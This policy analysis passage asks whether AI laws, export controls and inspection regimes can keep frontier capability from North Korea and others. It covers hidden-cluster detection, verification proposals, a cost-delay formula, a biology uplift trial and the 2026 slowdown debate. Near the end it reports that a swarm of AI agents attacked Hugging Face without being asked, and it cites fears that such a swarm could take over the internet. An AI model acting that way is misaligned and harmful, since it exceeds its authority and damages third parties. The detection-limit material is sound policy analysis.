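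It is hard to imagine an AI company moving abroad in secret. Hundreds or thousands of people would have to know, and the company would need to move millions of chips, whereas smugglers typically move a few thousand at a time. It could abandon its chips and start again abroad, but chipmakers depend on American technology, and any bank that helped the company would risk losing its American business.

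This forecast is about powers that no president has used against an AI developer, and parts of it are open to challenge. Redwood Research says it found no good estimates of how much of each company's computing power is in the United States. The emergency law also exempts "informational materials", which helped TikTok's side in court in 2020, and no court has settled whether model weights qualify. Researchers can also leave as individuals and take their knowledge with them. Redwood Research doubts that this would be enough to compete with the leaders, but it might well be enough to reproduce a capability one or two years old.

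If the argument is right, lawmakers can discount companies' threats to leave the country. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said it might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he took the remark back within days. Lobbying has worked better for the companies. Lancieri and colleagues attribute the California governor's 2024 veto of a stricter AI bill to lobbying and the fear of losing an innovation race.

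Redwood Research's case does not rule out a company moving between American states. Nussbaum notes that states already compete for business as offshore centres do, with Delaware attracting company registrations and South Dakota attracting trusts. But whether SB 53 applies does not depend on where a company has its headquarters, so an AI developer would gain little by moving from San Francisco to Texas.

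### Who has moved so far

There is no well-documented case of a frontier developer moving to another country to escape an AI law. The closest case is probably Manus, a company with Chinese founders that makes AI agents. It moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta. The comparison is imperfect because Manus built its product on other companies' models and seems to have moved to be closer to American investors and customers. Even after the move, China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 that it would review the sale, so leaving did not put the company out of Beijing's reach.

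Withheld products are much more common. Google closed its search engine in mainland China in 2010 rather than go on censoring results. OpenAI cut off ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after the data-protection authority objected. In 2024 Meta kept new models from European users, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment, and Apple delayed AI features there, blaming the EU's competition rules for digital markets. Neither company was responding to the AI Act alone, and Apple released its features in Europe the following spring.

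In an opinion piece, the FII Institute (2026), a Saudi-backed foundation, cites a survey of more than 1,000 technology firms. Nearly 60 per cent of developers in the EU and Britain reported delayed launches, and a third had removed features to comply with rules. The answers are self-reported and Britain is not subject to the AI Act, so the survey cannot show how much of the delay the Act caused.

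Withholding a product from a country with strict laws can leave people there with worse tools, but it does not stop people elsewhere from using the model. It may not even keep the model out of that country. For example, Meta's licence barred companies and individuals in the EU from using some of its open-weight models, but the files were on public websites.

The lack of relocations is also weak evidence that the laws are hard to escape, because companies have had little reason to move. The Commission's power to fine developers is four months old, New York's law has not taken effect, and the maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. Lancieri and colleagues call evasion relatively rare across industries, but they base this on examples, not a count. A law that forbade a profitable training run would give companies a much stronger reason to move.

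### A state that never signs up

A firm that relocates still wants something from the country it left, usually customers, which gives that country leverage over it. North Korea's AI institute sells nothing in Europe and raises no money in California, and no AI law outside North Korea applies to its work. Analysts who describe it as evading AI laws will therefore tend to recommend better enforcement, which would have no effect on it. Other states can instead withhold chips, block payments and close its accounts on hosted models.

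Some states that have signed no agreement are easier to influence than North Korea because they have more to lose commercially. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted American conditions on its data centres because it wanted American chips.

AI laws can still affect North Korea through the developers whose models it copies. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, published in July 2026, shows how far that goes:

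- **European Union.** Moonshot has duties if it offers K3 on the EU market, including the systemic-risk duties if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could fine Moonshot and order it to withdraw the model. Collecting the fine from a company in Beijing might be difficult.
- **California and New York.** No Chinese run is known to have reached 10^26 FLOP, so neither state's law applies.
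- **China.** The 2023 measures govern Moonshot's service for the Chinese public. The draft export rules could require a licence for the next model.
- **White House accord.** Moonshot did not sign.

None of these rules would take K3 away from a North Korean group that had downloaded it. For the question about the end of 2027, AI laws should therefore carry no weight on the training route. They matter on the copying route only if they change what Moonshot and the other Chinese developers publish next, and Beijing has far more power over that decision than Brussels or California.

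## Looking for undeclared AI projects

No AI law applies to a laboratory in Pyongyang, but the laboratory would still need a building, power and cooling for its chips, which outsiders may notice. An undeclared AI project is one that a state or group hides from those entitled to know about it. Hardly anyone is entitled to know at present, because no treaty obliges governments to declare their AI data centres. Intelligence agencies look for such projects anyway, but most published research concerns treaties that might exist one day.

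Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement of such a treaty into three jobs: stopping monitored chips from breaking the rules, steering new chips into monitored sites, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because violators can use smaller buildings as compute needs fall.

### What a large project exposes

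Sales records can link most chips to an owner. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Of these, 15.7 million trace to a particular company, 1.1 million are in China, and 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller firms and unknown owners. They think further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, which puts a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. The limit is loose because that million includes chips held by resellers and universities with poor records as well as by smugglers, and because chips may have moved since their first sale. A cluster of 1,700 H100s, the smallest that might let North Korea match Grok 4 by the end of 2027, would be less than 0.01 per cent of the world's stock.

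Electricity use is another sign of a data centre, which draws power at a nearly constant rate, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) relies partly on utility records, which governments can share more easily than most intelligence. It also notes that transmission lines are visible even in public satellite images. But aluminium smelters and desalination plants need comparable amounts of power, and cryptocurrency mines have the same constant demand. American officials have identified 137 such mines in the United States. An uncooperative state can also withhold its utility records or generate power off the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that some aircraft carriers' reactors already produce up to the low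 hundreds of megawatts.

Construction is easier to watch from abroad. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched satellite images of the county, found freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. As of December 2026, they estimate that their database covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Most of those sites are in the United States, where companies announce their plans and file permits, and the same method would find fewer sites in a country where companies did neither.

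Analysts can misread even a site in plain view. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and arrived at an impossible estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling equipment outside, though a single one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Heat shows whether a building is in use. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, a survey by SynMax, which sells this kind of monitoring, describes a drone flight over a 50-megawatt data centre that was supposed to have started up. The cooling units on the roof were cold, so the site was not yet running. But any busy factory is also warm, and a state can keep drones out of its airspace.

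Monitoring a site's internet traffic reveals little about training, because the heavy traffic runs between chips inside the building. The text used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3 would come to about 60 terabytes at roughly four bytes a token, and an ordinary one-gigabit line could carry that in under six days. Serving millions of users, or training one model across several distant sites, would produce much more outside traffic. North Korea's few internet connections run through Chinese and Russian carriers, so China and Russia are best placed to notice unusual traffic.

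The remaining clue is the specialists a project needs. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) estimates that the relevant researchers number in the thousands or tens of thousands. An agency can watch where they work and which topics they stop publishing on. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected a secret bomb project because foreign physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. A halt in publishing is a weaker clue today, since commercial AI laboratories also keep their methods secret. A project that copies known methods needs fewer people, which makes it harder to spot. North Korea's programmers already work for the state, so foreigners would see no recruitment.

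### Ten thousand chips in megawatts

A cluster of 10,000 H100s is near the top of the range that North Korea would need to match Grok 4 with the methods expected at the end of 2027. Epoch AI's formulas convert the cluster's size into power demand as follows.

1. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 per chip. Ten thousand chips therefore need 12.75 megawatts.
2. Other computing equipment adds 14 per cent, which brings the total to 14.5 megawatts.
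3. Cooling and electrical losses multiply that by up to 1.4 at an ordinary site, or 1.2 at one run by a company such as Google. The whole site needs 17 to 20 megawatts at its peak.

A cement works uses around 100 kilowatt-hours per tonne of cement, so 20 megawatts would supply one that makes about 1.8 million tonnes a year, which is a large but ordinary industrial site. The works would have a kiln and probably a quarry nearby, while the chips could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres.

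A real site gives a similar conversion. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a data centre in Nebraska has the computing power of 199,000 H100s and uses 237 megawatts, before cooling. That is about 1.2 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, compared with 1.45 in step 2, a plausible difference because Google uses other chips, some of them newer. Epoch AI projects that the site will need only 0.44 kilowatts per H100 equivalent by late 2028. With hardware that efficient, the building in the example could do the work of 33,000 H100s on the same amount of electricity. Outsiders will therefore find it increasingly hard to judge a site's computing power from its electricity demand.

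| H100s | Peak demand | Cooling equipment | Ordinary site with similar demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 200 MW | large arrays of towers or chillers | aluminium smelter making 125,000 tonnes a year |
| 10,000 | 20 MW | cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | large cement works |
| 1,000 | 2 MW | air-cooled chillers | large hospital |
| 100 | 0.2 MW | ordinary air-conditioning units | supermarket |

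Cooling equipment reveals the larger sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a survey of American commercial buildings in which only 3 per cent of those under about 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower. An array of towers beside a building a tenth of that size would look odd. But the cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hotel or hospital, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

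The estimate that satellites can detect data centres down to about 10 megawatts rests on one test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who built software to recognise them in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four sites are a small sample, and their owners were not hiding them. Intelligence agencies may do better with smaller sites, but deliberate concealment makes the search harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think one of 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

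At about two kilowatts a chip, North Korea's hypothetical Grok 4 cluster would need 6 to 23 megawatts, rather than the 4 to 16 estimated earlier. It would need 3.5 megawatts if North Korea could also distil a stronger model. The cluster could therefore fall above or below the threshold from Clymer's software.

### Declaring and inspecting

Since outside observation is so limited, most proposals ask governments to declare their large clusters and let inspectors check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, distinguishes between checking that declared uses of chips comply with the rules and checking that nobody is using chips without declaring it. It adds that a cheat will exploit the weaker check, so strict inspection of declared sites achieves little if hidden ones are easy to build.

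Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check on AI projects that use thousands of chips for months. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. Inspectors could use these to confirm that a company had trained the model it said it had, possibly without seeing its code or weights. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. Governments could start on these soon, but Baker and colleagues expect a determined state to get round the technical methods until engineers have solved several open problems. The six methods would not cover smaller projects, such as a gang fine-tuning a model on 30 chips.

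A better-known idea is an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would set common safeguards, monitor whether countries follow them and eventually audit data centres. He pairs the agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Only countries the agency had certified could import the best chips, and each chip would have an identity number in a registry. Random audits would check the chips' locations against the registry.

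The auditors could confirm that a member's registered chips were in place and, if the later stages worked, that nobody had used them for an unreported training run. But they could not rule out a hidden cluster of smuggled chips in a country that never joined. Belfield's scheme also assumes that the most capable models will keep needing enormous amounts of compute. He says it would be much less compelling if better algorithms greatly reduced that need, as they have for any fixed level of capability.

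Some proposals would cover much smaller projects. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor those above 10^22, and monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100s. At 25 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s would reach the monitoring threshold in a month and the ban threshold in eight years. They would use about 33 kilowatts, and no method in this section could detect them from outside. Enforcing such a rule would depend on owners declaring their chips and on people reporting those who did not.

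Scher starts from the draft treaty and asks how inspectors could check limits on research itself. He lists 28 measures, some of them not yet usable, and rates whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective against covert projects. He models payments to whistleblowers on a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that offers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For inspections at short notice, he cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member demand an inspection of any facility in another member state, with no right of refusal, though no member has ever done so.

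Another of Scher's measures would have inspectors review the code of training runs on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. A secret laboratory could still make a discovery on a few hidden chips, but it would risk exposure if it used the discovery on a large declared cluster. Inspectors with access to new models could also test them for improvements that declared work could not explain. None of this would confirm that no secret data centre exists, which Scher calls the hardest problem. He also leaves open which research a treaty would prohibit, which largely determines how hard checking would be.

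### Is there too little to see?

In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper on why rivals fail to cooperate, Dasdan (2025) argues that AI agreements are close to impossible to verify. AI development happens in software, so developers can train in secret and anyone can copy and modify the weights. By contrast, he says, inspectors can observe chemical weapons facilities and nuclear materials. His argument holds for only some kinds of AI work.

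He is mostly wrong about large training runs. A run on 100,000 H100s needs as much power as a smelter and billions of dollars' worth of chips from a supply chain that a handful of companies control. But finding the building is not enough. Epoch AI often cannot tell which company is using a data centre it has measured, and an outsider cannot see whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. A government could run a secret project inside a declared data centre, and inspectors would need access to the chips or the staff to discover it.

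He is mostly right about small runs. US rules let a restricted company rent 750 H100s, which is enough for a DeepSeek-sized run and would draw only about 1.5 megawatts. Outsiders might learn of such a project from a seller, an employee or a hacked computer, but they would be unlikely to spot it from above.

Algorithmic research is easier still to hide at the start. Scher cites a study of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had produced about half of them with less than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity, or around 10^21 FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour and 25 per cent utilisation, 10^21 FLOP costs roughly $2,200. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But researchers need much bigger runs to test whether an idea works in a large model, and those runs are more likely to attract attention. If AI systems take over most of the research,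 a project will need fewer people and so have fewer potential whistleblowers.

Scher suggests that making such research a crime might cut the total effort to 1–10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls this estimate speculative. A ban could discourage commercial laboratories even if inspectors seldom caught anyone, but it would have much less effect on a state that had ordered the research.

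### The nuclear comparison

North Korea has already evaded one inspection system. It joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept IAEA inspections until 1992. The inspectors' samples soon suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, the government refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze the plutonium programme, but North Korea then pursued uranium enrichment with centrifuges and designs from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006.

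In 2010 North Korean officials showed the American physicist Siegfried Hecker a hall that they said held 2,000 centrifuges. Satellites had photographed the surrounding Yongbyon nuclear complex for decades, and outsiders knew of the building but not what was in it.

Nuclear weapons and AI are most comparable in their need for a scarce physical input. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a frontier model needs advanced chips. In both cases a state under embargo has to get the input through front companies and smugglers, and other states can watch for that. Chips are easier to control by one measure, the number of suppliers. Belfield notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list, while only one to three companies can perform many steps in making AI chips. North Korea learned to build centrifuges at home, but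 it could not build a factory for H100s, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret one infeasible anywhere today.

Inspectors have advantages with nuclear material that they lack with chips. Plutonium carries evidence of when and how it was made, which is how the IAEA caught the false declaration in 1992. A wiped chip holds no evidence of the models it trained, unless it has the tamper-proof logs that Baker and colleagues want. Inspectors can also check how enriched uranium is. Power stations mostly use uranium enriched to below 5 per cent, while bombs usually need around 90 per cent. Training compute is a much cruder measure of what a model can be used for.

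The nuclear comparison fails for the finished product. Each bomb needs its own kilograms of material, so the IAEA can do its job largely by accounting for that material. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, and the original owner loses nothing that an inspector could find missing. Nobody could track every copy of Kimi K3, for example. Once a model is public, an inspection system can only limit how many chips a state has to run it on.

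### What a failed search is worth

A failed search is stronger evidence against a large AI project than against a small one, a difference that is often overlooked. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that North Korea has a cluster of 10,000 H100s, and a 70 per cent chance that a search would find it if it existed. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the cluster exists falls to about 1.6 per cent. Suppose the analyst also thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that North Korea has the 24 modern chips needed to run one copy of Kimi K3, but only a 2 per cent chance that a search would find them if they existed. A failed search then lowers the probability only to about 59.5 per cent. All four starting figures are illustrative, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values.

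At the end of 2027, a failed search would be fair evidence against a large North Korean training project but almost no evidence against a small one. Genians learned of Kimsuky's own AI servers by investigating the hackers. Analysts studying the copying route will probably learn more from such investigations, chip sellers and defectors than from satellite images.

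## Estimating how long a restriction will hold

A restriction on training can hold only while the training needs a cluster too large to hide or too expensive to buy. Each year the same capability takes fewer chips and less money, so more states and groups can get it, and the governments enforcing the restriction have more actors to watch.

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models each actor as weighing a capability's value to it against the cost of getting it. Once someone has demonstrated the capability at the frontier, the cost starts to fall, and actors who value it less begin to find it worth getting. Governments trying to keep it from untrustworthy actors will tolerate only so much access. As demand grows, the gap between demand and tolerated access widens, and enforcement takes more work even if the rules stay the same.

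The controls fail when they require more work than governments can sustain. Sytsma concludes that failure requires three conditions to hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them.

Export controls and rules on cloud access raise the cost of getting a capability. In Sytsma's model, they change the decision only for actors who find the capability just about worth its price. These restrictions hold for a limited period, which governments can extend by choosing enforcement methods whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises.

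The number of actors able to train a model at a given scale can rise quickly. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, cite an estimate that the compute for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3. Falling costs explain only part of that growth, because budgets also grew. Anyone who had set out in 2020 to supervise every developer at GPT-3's scale would have had 29 to supervise by 2024.

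An invented example shows how much the method of enforcement matters. Suppose ten actors can afford a capability today, the number doubles whenever the cost halves, and the cost falls fourfold a year. After three years, 640 actors can afford it. An agency that needs one inspector for every ten actors would then need 64 inspectors instead of one, while an agency that watches the few companies that make advanced chips would have about the same amount of work as today. BIS's November 2026 rule moves towards the second method by making chip suppliers do much of the checking.

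AI may help governments keep up with evasion only if they invest enough in it. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, a theoretical paper, models a regulator and a firm that keeps redesigning its conduct to get round the rules. Below a certain level of investment, the regulator catches more violations without reducing the harm, because the firm carries on redesigning, and cases pile up if people have to review each one. The threshold is higher if the firm uses AI too. The model is not about AI proliferation, but an export-control office that flags more suspicious shipments than its staff can investigate would have much the same problem.

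### The delay that a higher price buys

A rough estimate of the delay needs only two numbers. The calculation below is simple arithmetic and does not come from Sytsma. Suppose an actor will get a capability once the cost falls to a certain sum, either because it has no more money or because the capability is worth no more to it. The cost falls by a factor f each year, and a control multiplies it by k. The actor must then wait until the falling cost has cancelled out the increase:

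> f^delay = k
> delay in years = ln(k) ÷ ln(f)

If a control triples the cost and the cost falls fourfold a year, the delay is ln 3 ÷ ln 4, or 0.79 years (about nine and a half months). If the cost falls sixteenfold a year, the delay from the same control is less than five months.

| Control multiplies the cost by | Delay if cost falls 4× a year | 8× a year | 16× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 4 months | 3 months |
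| 3 | 9.5 months | 6 months | 5 months |
| 10 | 20 months | 13 months | 10 months |
| 100 | 40 months | 27 months | 20 months |

The lowest rate suits a group working from published methods, and the highest suits one that can also distil a stronger model.

The actor's budget does not appear in the formula, so a control delays a rich state and a poor gang equally, though the state's delay starts earlier. If the cost falls fourfold each year, a control that triples it delays the actor by nine and a half months in total, even if the control lasts five years. Governments must double the cost again for each extra six months. A growing budget shortens the delay, so a group whose budget grows by half each year would wait about seven months instead of nine and a half.

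Estimating k is hard because it depends on who is buying. A state that no cloud company will serve has to buy its chips. For Grok 4, buying the cluster and site would have cost about fourteen times as much as renting the chips for the final run. With a k of 14, the formula gives a delay of almost two years at the fourfold rate and almost one at the sixteenfold rate. These estimates are probably too long, since a buyer can reuse the chips. By contrast, a Chinese company that could rent chips in Malaysia at about the ordinary price before the November 2026 rule had a k close to 1, so the ban on sales barely delayed the work it did there.

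A control can also slow the fall in cost. At the slowest forecast rate, an actor with $20 million waits two years and ten months for a capability that costs $1 billion today. If it can never get newer chips, it waits about eight months longer, even if it pays the normal price for today's chips. If it pays three times the normal price, the extra wait is 20 months. Controls that keep an actor on old hardware therefore last longer than the table suggests.

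### Shortages, other routes and actors who ignore price

The formula assumes that an actor with enough money can get what it needs, which is often untrue of chips and almost always untrue of experienced engineers. The November 2026 rule lets a restricted company rent about 750 H100s without a licence. Finishing Grok 4's final training run in 100 days would have taken 137 times as many. The company cannot close that gap by paying more, so it must wait for better algorithms. If those cut the compute needed by a factor of three to six a year from July 2025, when Grok 4 came out, an equivalent 100-day run would fit within the limit between spring 2028 and the start of 2030.

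A limit on quantity can delay an actor by years, rather than the months gained from a higher price, if enforcers can make the actor comply. At a threefold annual rate, BIS would have to lower the ceiling from 750 chips to 28 in three years to keep the delay from shrinking. Running one copy of a very large model takes about 28 chips, so the rule would then cover many ordinary businesses. Bernardi and colleagues think overseeing ever-smaller actors would be difficult and undesirable, and that a fixed capability limit might one day have to cover individual citizens.

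For an actor that can download a model with the capability, the delay is zero, whatever k is. Commey shows that withholding a model can therefore hurt the wrong people. In his mathematical model, while the developer withholds the weights, the expected gap between a well-placed actor and a poorly placed one is the AI model's usefulness multiplied by the difference in their chances of finding a substitute. If a state hacking group has a 90 per cent chance of finding one within a year and the IT staff of a small hospital have a 30 per cent chance, withholding the model leaves the hospital behind by an expected 60 per cent of the model's usefulness. Releasing the model could still raise the total risk, because criminals who had no substitute would get it too.

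Finally, some governments will accept almost any hardship to get a restricted technology. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* cites the Pakistani leader Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who was ready to have his country "eat grass or leaves" to get a nuclear bomb. Governments like that could usually succeed with time and luck. Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons, and the article attributes this mainly to the great majority of states weighing the drawbacks and benefits and deciding against them. The nuclear policy scholars Allison and Herzog (2025) give the nonproliferation regime more credit.

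The two explanations overlap, since international pressure is one of the drawbacks a government weighs. They are less reassuring about AI, because a bomb is useful for very little except deterrence and war, and having one brings sanctions. A government that acquires a strong AI model can use it to write software and translate documents, and other states may never find out. An analyst should therefore expect a larger share of governments to want the capability. The formula should be applied only with great caution to a state like North Korea, which has already accepted decades of sanctions to keep its weapons.

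### Using the time

Sytsma advises using the time a restriction provides to work on defences and on the inputs specific to each kind of harm. To infect people or empty bank accounts, a person with a model also needs materials, equipment, skill or a way to move money. Some of these may stay scarce and easy to regulate long after the model is widely available.

Bernardi and colleagues set out where governments can act. Somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Export controls and safety filters work on development and spread. Everything after that they call adaptation, which they compare with preparing for climate change instead of cutting emissions. They use the example of a criminal who writes deceptive emails with an AI model to get into a company's files:

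- To **avoid** the attack, the company can make its staff's names and contact details harder to find, and the state can threaten punishment.
- To **defend** against it, the company can train its staff to spot such emails and let very few of them open sensitive files.
- To **remedy** the damage, the company can plant misleading documents among the real ones, so that a thief cannot trust what he stole.

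Hacking needs no rare material beyond the chips, so most of the defence has to be in software and networks. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report on AI and cyber security, argues that AI could end up helping either attackers or defenders more, and that governments can help decide which by funding AI research that favours defenders. Hackers who want money also have to get it out, and after the Binance theft, governments and companies froze, seized or returned almost half of what was taken. That control worked without anyone knowing whether the hackers had used AI.

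Biological and chemical weapons depend much more on physical goods. Since 1985 the Australia Group, an informal group of governments, has coordinated export controls on chemicals, disease-causing organisms and equipment that could help make such weapons. Since 2009 members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body, have screened synthetic DNA orders and customers. These controls apply whichever AI model a buyer has used, so better models do not directly weaken them, though a model could help a buyer deceive the people doing the checks.

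One objection to relying on this is that legitimate laboratories also bear the cost of controls on materials. Another is that defences can take longer to build than the delay a control provides. A hospital or water company may run the same equipment for ten years, far longer than a delay of nine and a half months. Potential victims also bear much of the cost of defences, and they may have less money than the AI companies. In another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) replies that damaging AI incidents may become a lasting feature of life, and that a country's gains from AI depend on what is left after paying for those incidents. On that view, resilience would be worth its cost even if the controls held.

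### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The argument for controlling inputs assumes that a model's advice is not enough to do harm. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption by randomly assigning 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, to two groups. One group had only the internet. The other also had the best language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

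Each participant worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Together, the five tasks modelled reverse genetics (building a virus from its known genetic sequence) using a harmless virus. Nobody taught the participants the methods or told them which supplies to use, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff judging the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

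| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Rate for core tasks assumed in planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Rate for core tasks forecast by outside experts | 27.0% | 12.0% |

The models made no significant difference to the main measure. The gap in the cell-growing task just missed statistical significance, though it was significant when the analysis covered only people who attended at least 35 sessions. Participants with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

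The trial is weak evidence that models do not help. So few people in either group finished that it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. It is better evidence that novices find the work hard, since over 90 per cent of both groups failed even though the laboratory was already built and stocked. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model, perhaps because watching a technique teaches more than reading about it. The models also often gave wrong DNA sequences and suggested the wrong supplies, errors that a beginner could not easily recognise.

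These results support only part of Sytsma's argument. They suggest that hands-on skill is a scarce input, but governments cannot license skill. Materials are easier to control, but Hong and colleagues supplied them and left out setting up a laboratory, so the trial did not test whether controls on buying materials or setting up a laboratory would stop anyone. Five people also completed the core tasks without AI, so the skill is scarce but attainable.

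Every model in the trial is also now more than a year old, and OpenAI's GPT-5 was available to participants only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues say that newer biology systems such as Biomni Lab make far fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing protocols, the kind of errors that held participants back in assembling DNA. They warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst a frontier model could do. Before the results came out, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that existing models already increased the danger, and they wanted tests that measure how well a model can guide a person through the steps that matter for success. An assessment of 2027 can start from the trial's 2025 result, which probably understates how much models will help.

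### North Korea's window

North Korea can already download a model that is as good at finding software flaws as the best models of late 2025 were, so restrictions can no longer keep that level of capability from it.

The formula does not apply to the jump in hacking skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed in April 2026, because there is no price to track. The main restriction is the developers' decision to keep the weights private, so the best guide is how long open models have taken to catch up, which AISI puts at four to seven months. Kimi K3 was still well behind on exploits in July, but the end of 2027 is 20 months after the jump, about three times AISI's upper figure. An open model will probably have caught up by then, unless China's export rules stop companies from publishing one.

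That gives defenders between a few months and about a year from December 2026. They could use the strongest closed models during that time to find and repair flaws, starting with the targets North Korea's hackers have preferred, such as cryptocurrency exchanges. The repairs would still hold after an open model catches up, and exchanges can prepare to freeze stolen money whichever model the thieves use.

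## Weighing whether restraint by leading powers favours others

If the companies that build the strongest closed models slowed down, defenders might get more time to prepare before open models catch up, but foreign developers might also use the time to overtake those companies.

Opponents of a slowdown expect foreign developers to overtake American ones. The best Chinese open models are only four to seven months behind in hacking, so if the United States halved the speed of its developers and China did not slow its own, Chinese companies could have the strongest models in the world within a year or two. The dangerous abilities that Americans had put off building would appear anyway, in models made under Chinese law or published for anyone to download, and American companies and agencies would have no better models to defend themselves with. On this view, the United States would give up its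 lead without making anyone safer.

The argument that restraint by leading powers favours others depends on four claims: the rival can catch up, catching up gives it something that matters, the leader's slowdown does not also slow the rival, and the leader ends up less able to defend itself.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

The proposal that opponents have in mind came from the head of Anthropic, Amodei (2026), who argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that developers must improve their models more slowly. Calls for a pause had made little sense to him in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts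 open models, without being asked to. He fears that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

Amodei proposes three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its staff, as Anthropic has already promised to do. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He does not want a halt, but he thinks even an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His essay links to an open letter by AI company employees. Infobae's *CEO de Anthropic culpó a China de ser el “dilema más difícil”* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic, said some people in the industry were afraid.

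The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal, but President Trump rejected it because "whoever wins AI wins" (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Leavy (2026) agrees with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

Amodei accepts part of the opponents' argument. He told CBS that the hardest dilemma was China or another country carrying on while Western companies slowed down. He therefore wants to combine the slowdown with limits on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against model theft, and measures against distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further, outlining a law that would include a speed limit on AI self-improvement. He still called a pause infeasible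 and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

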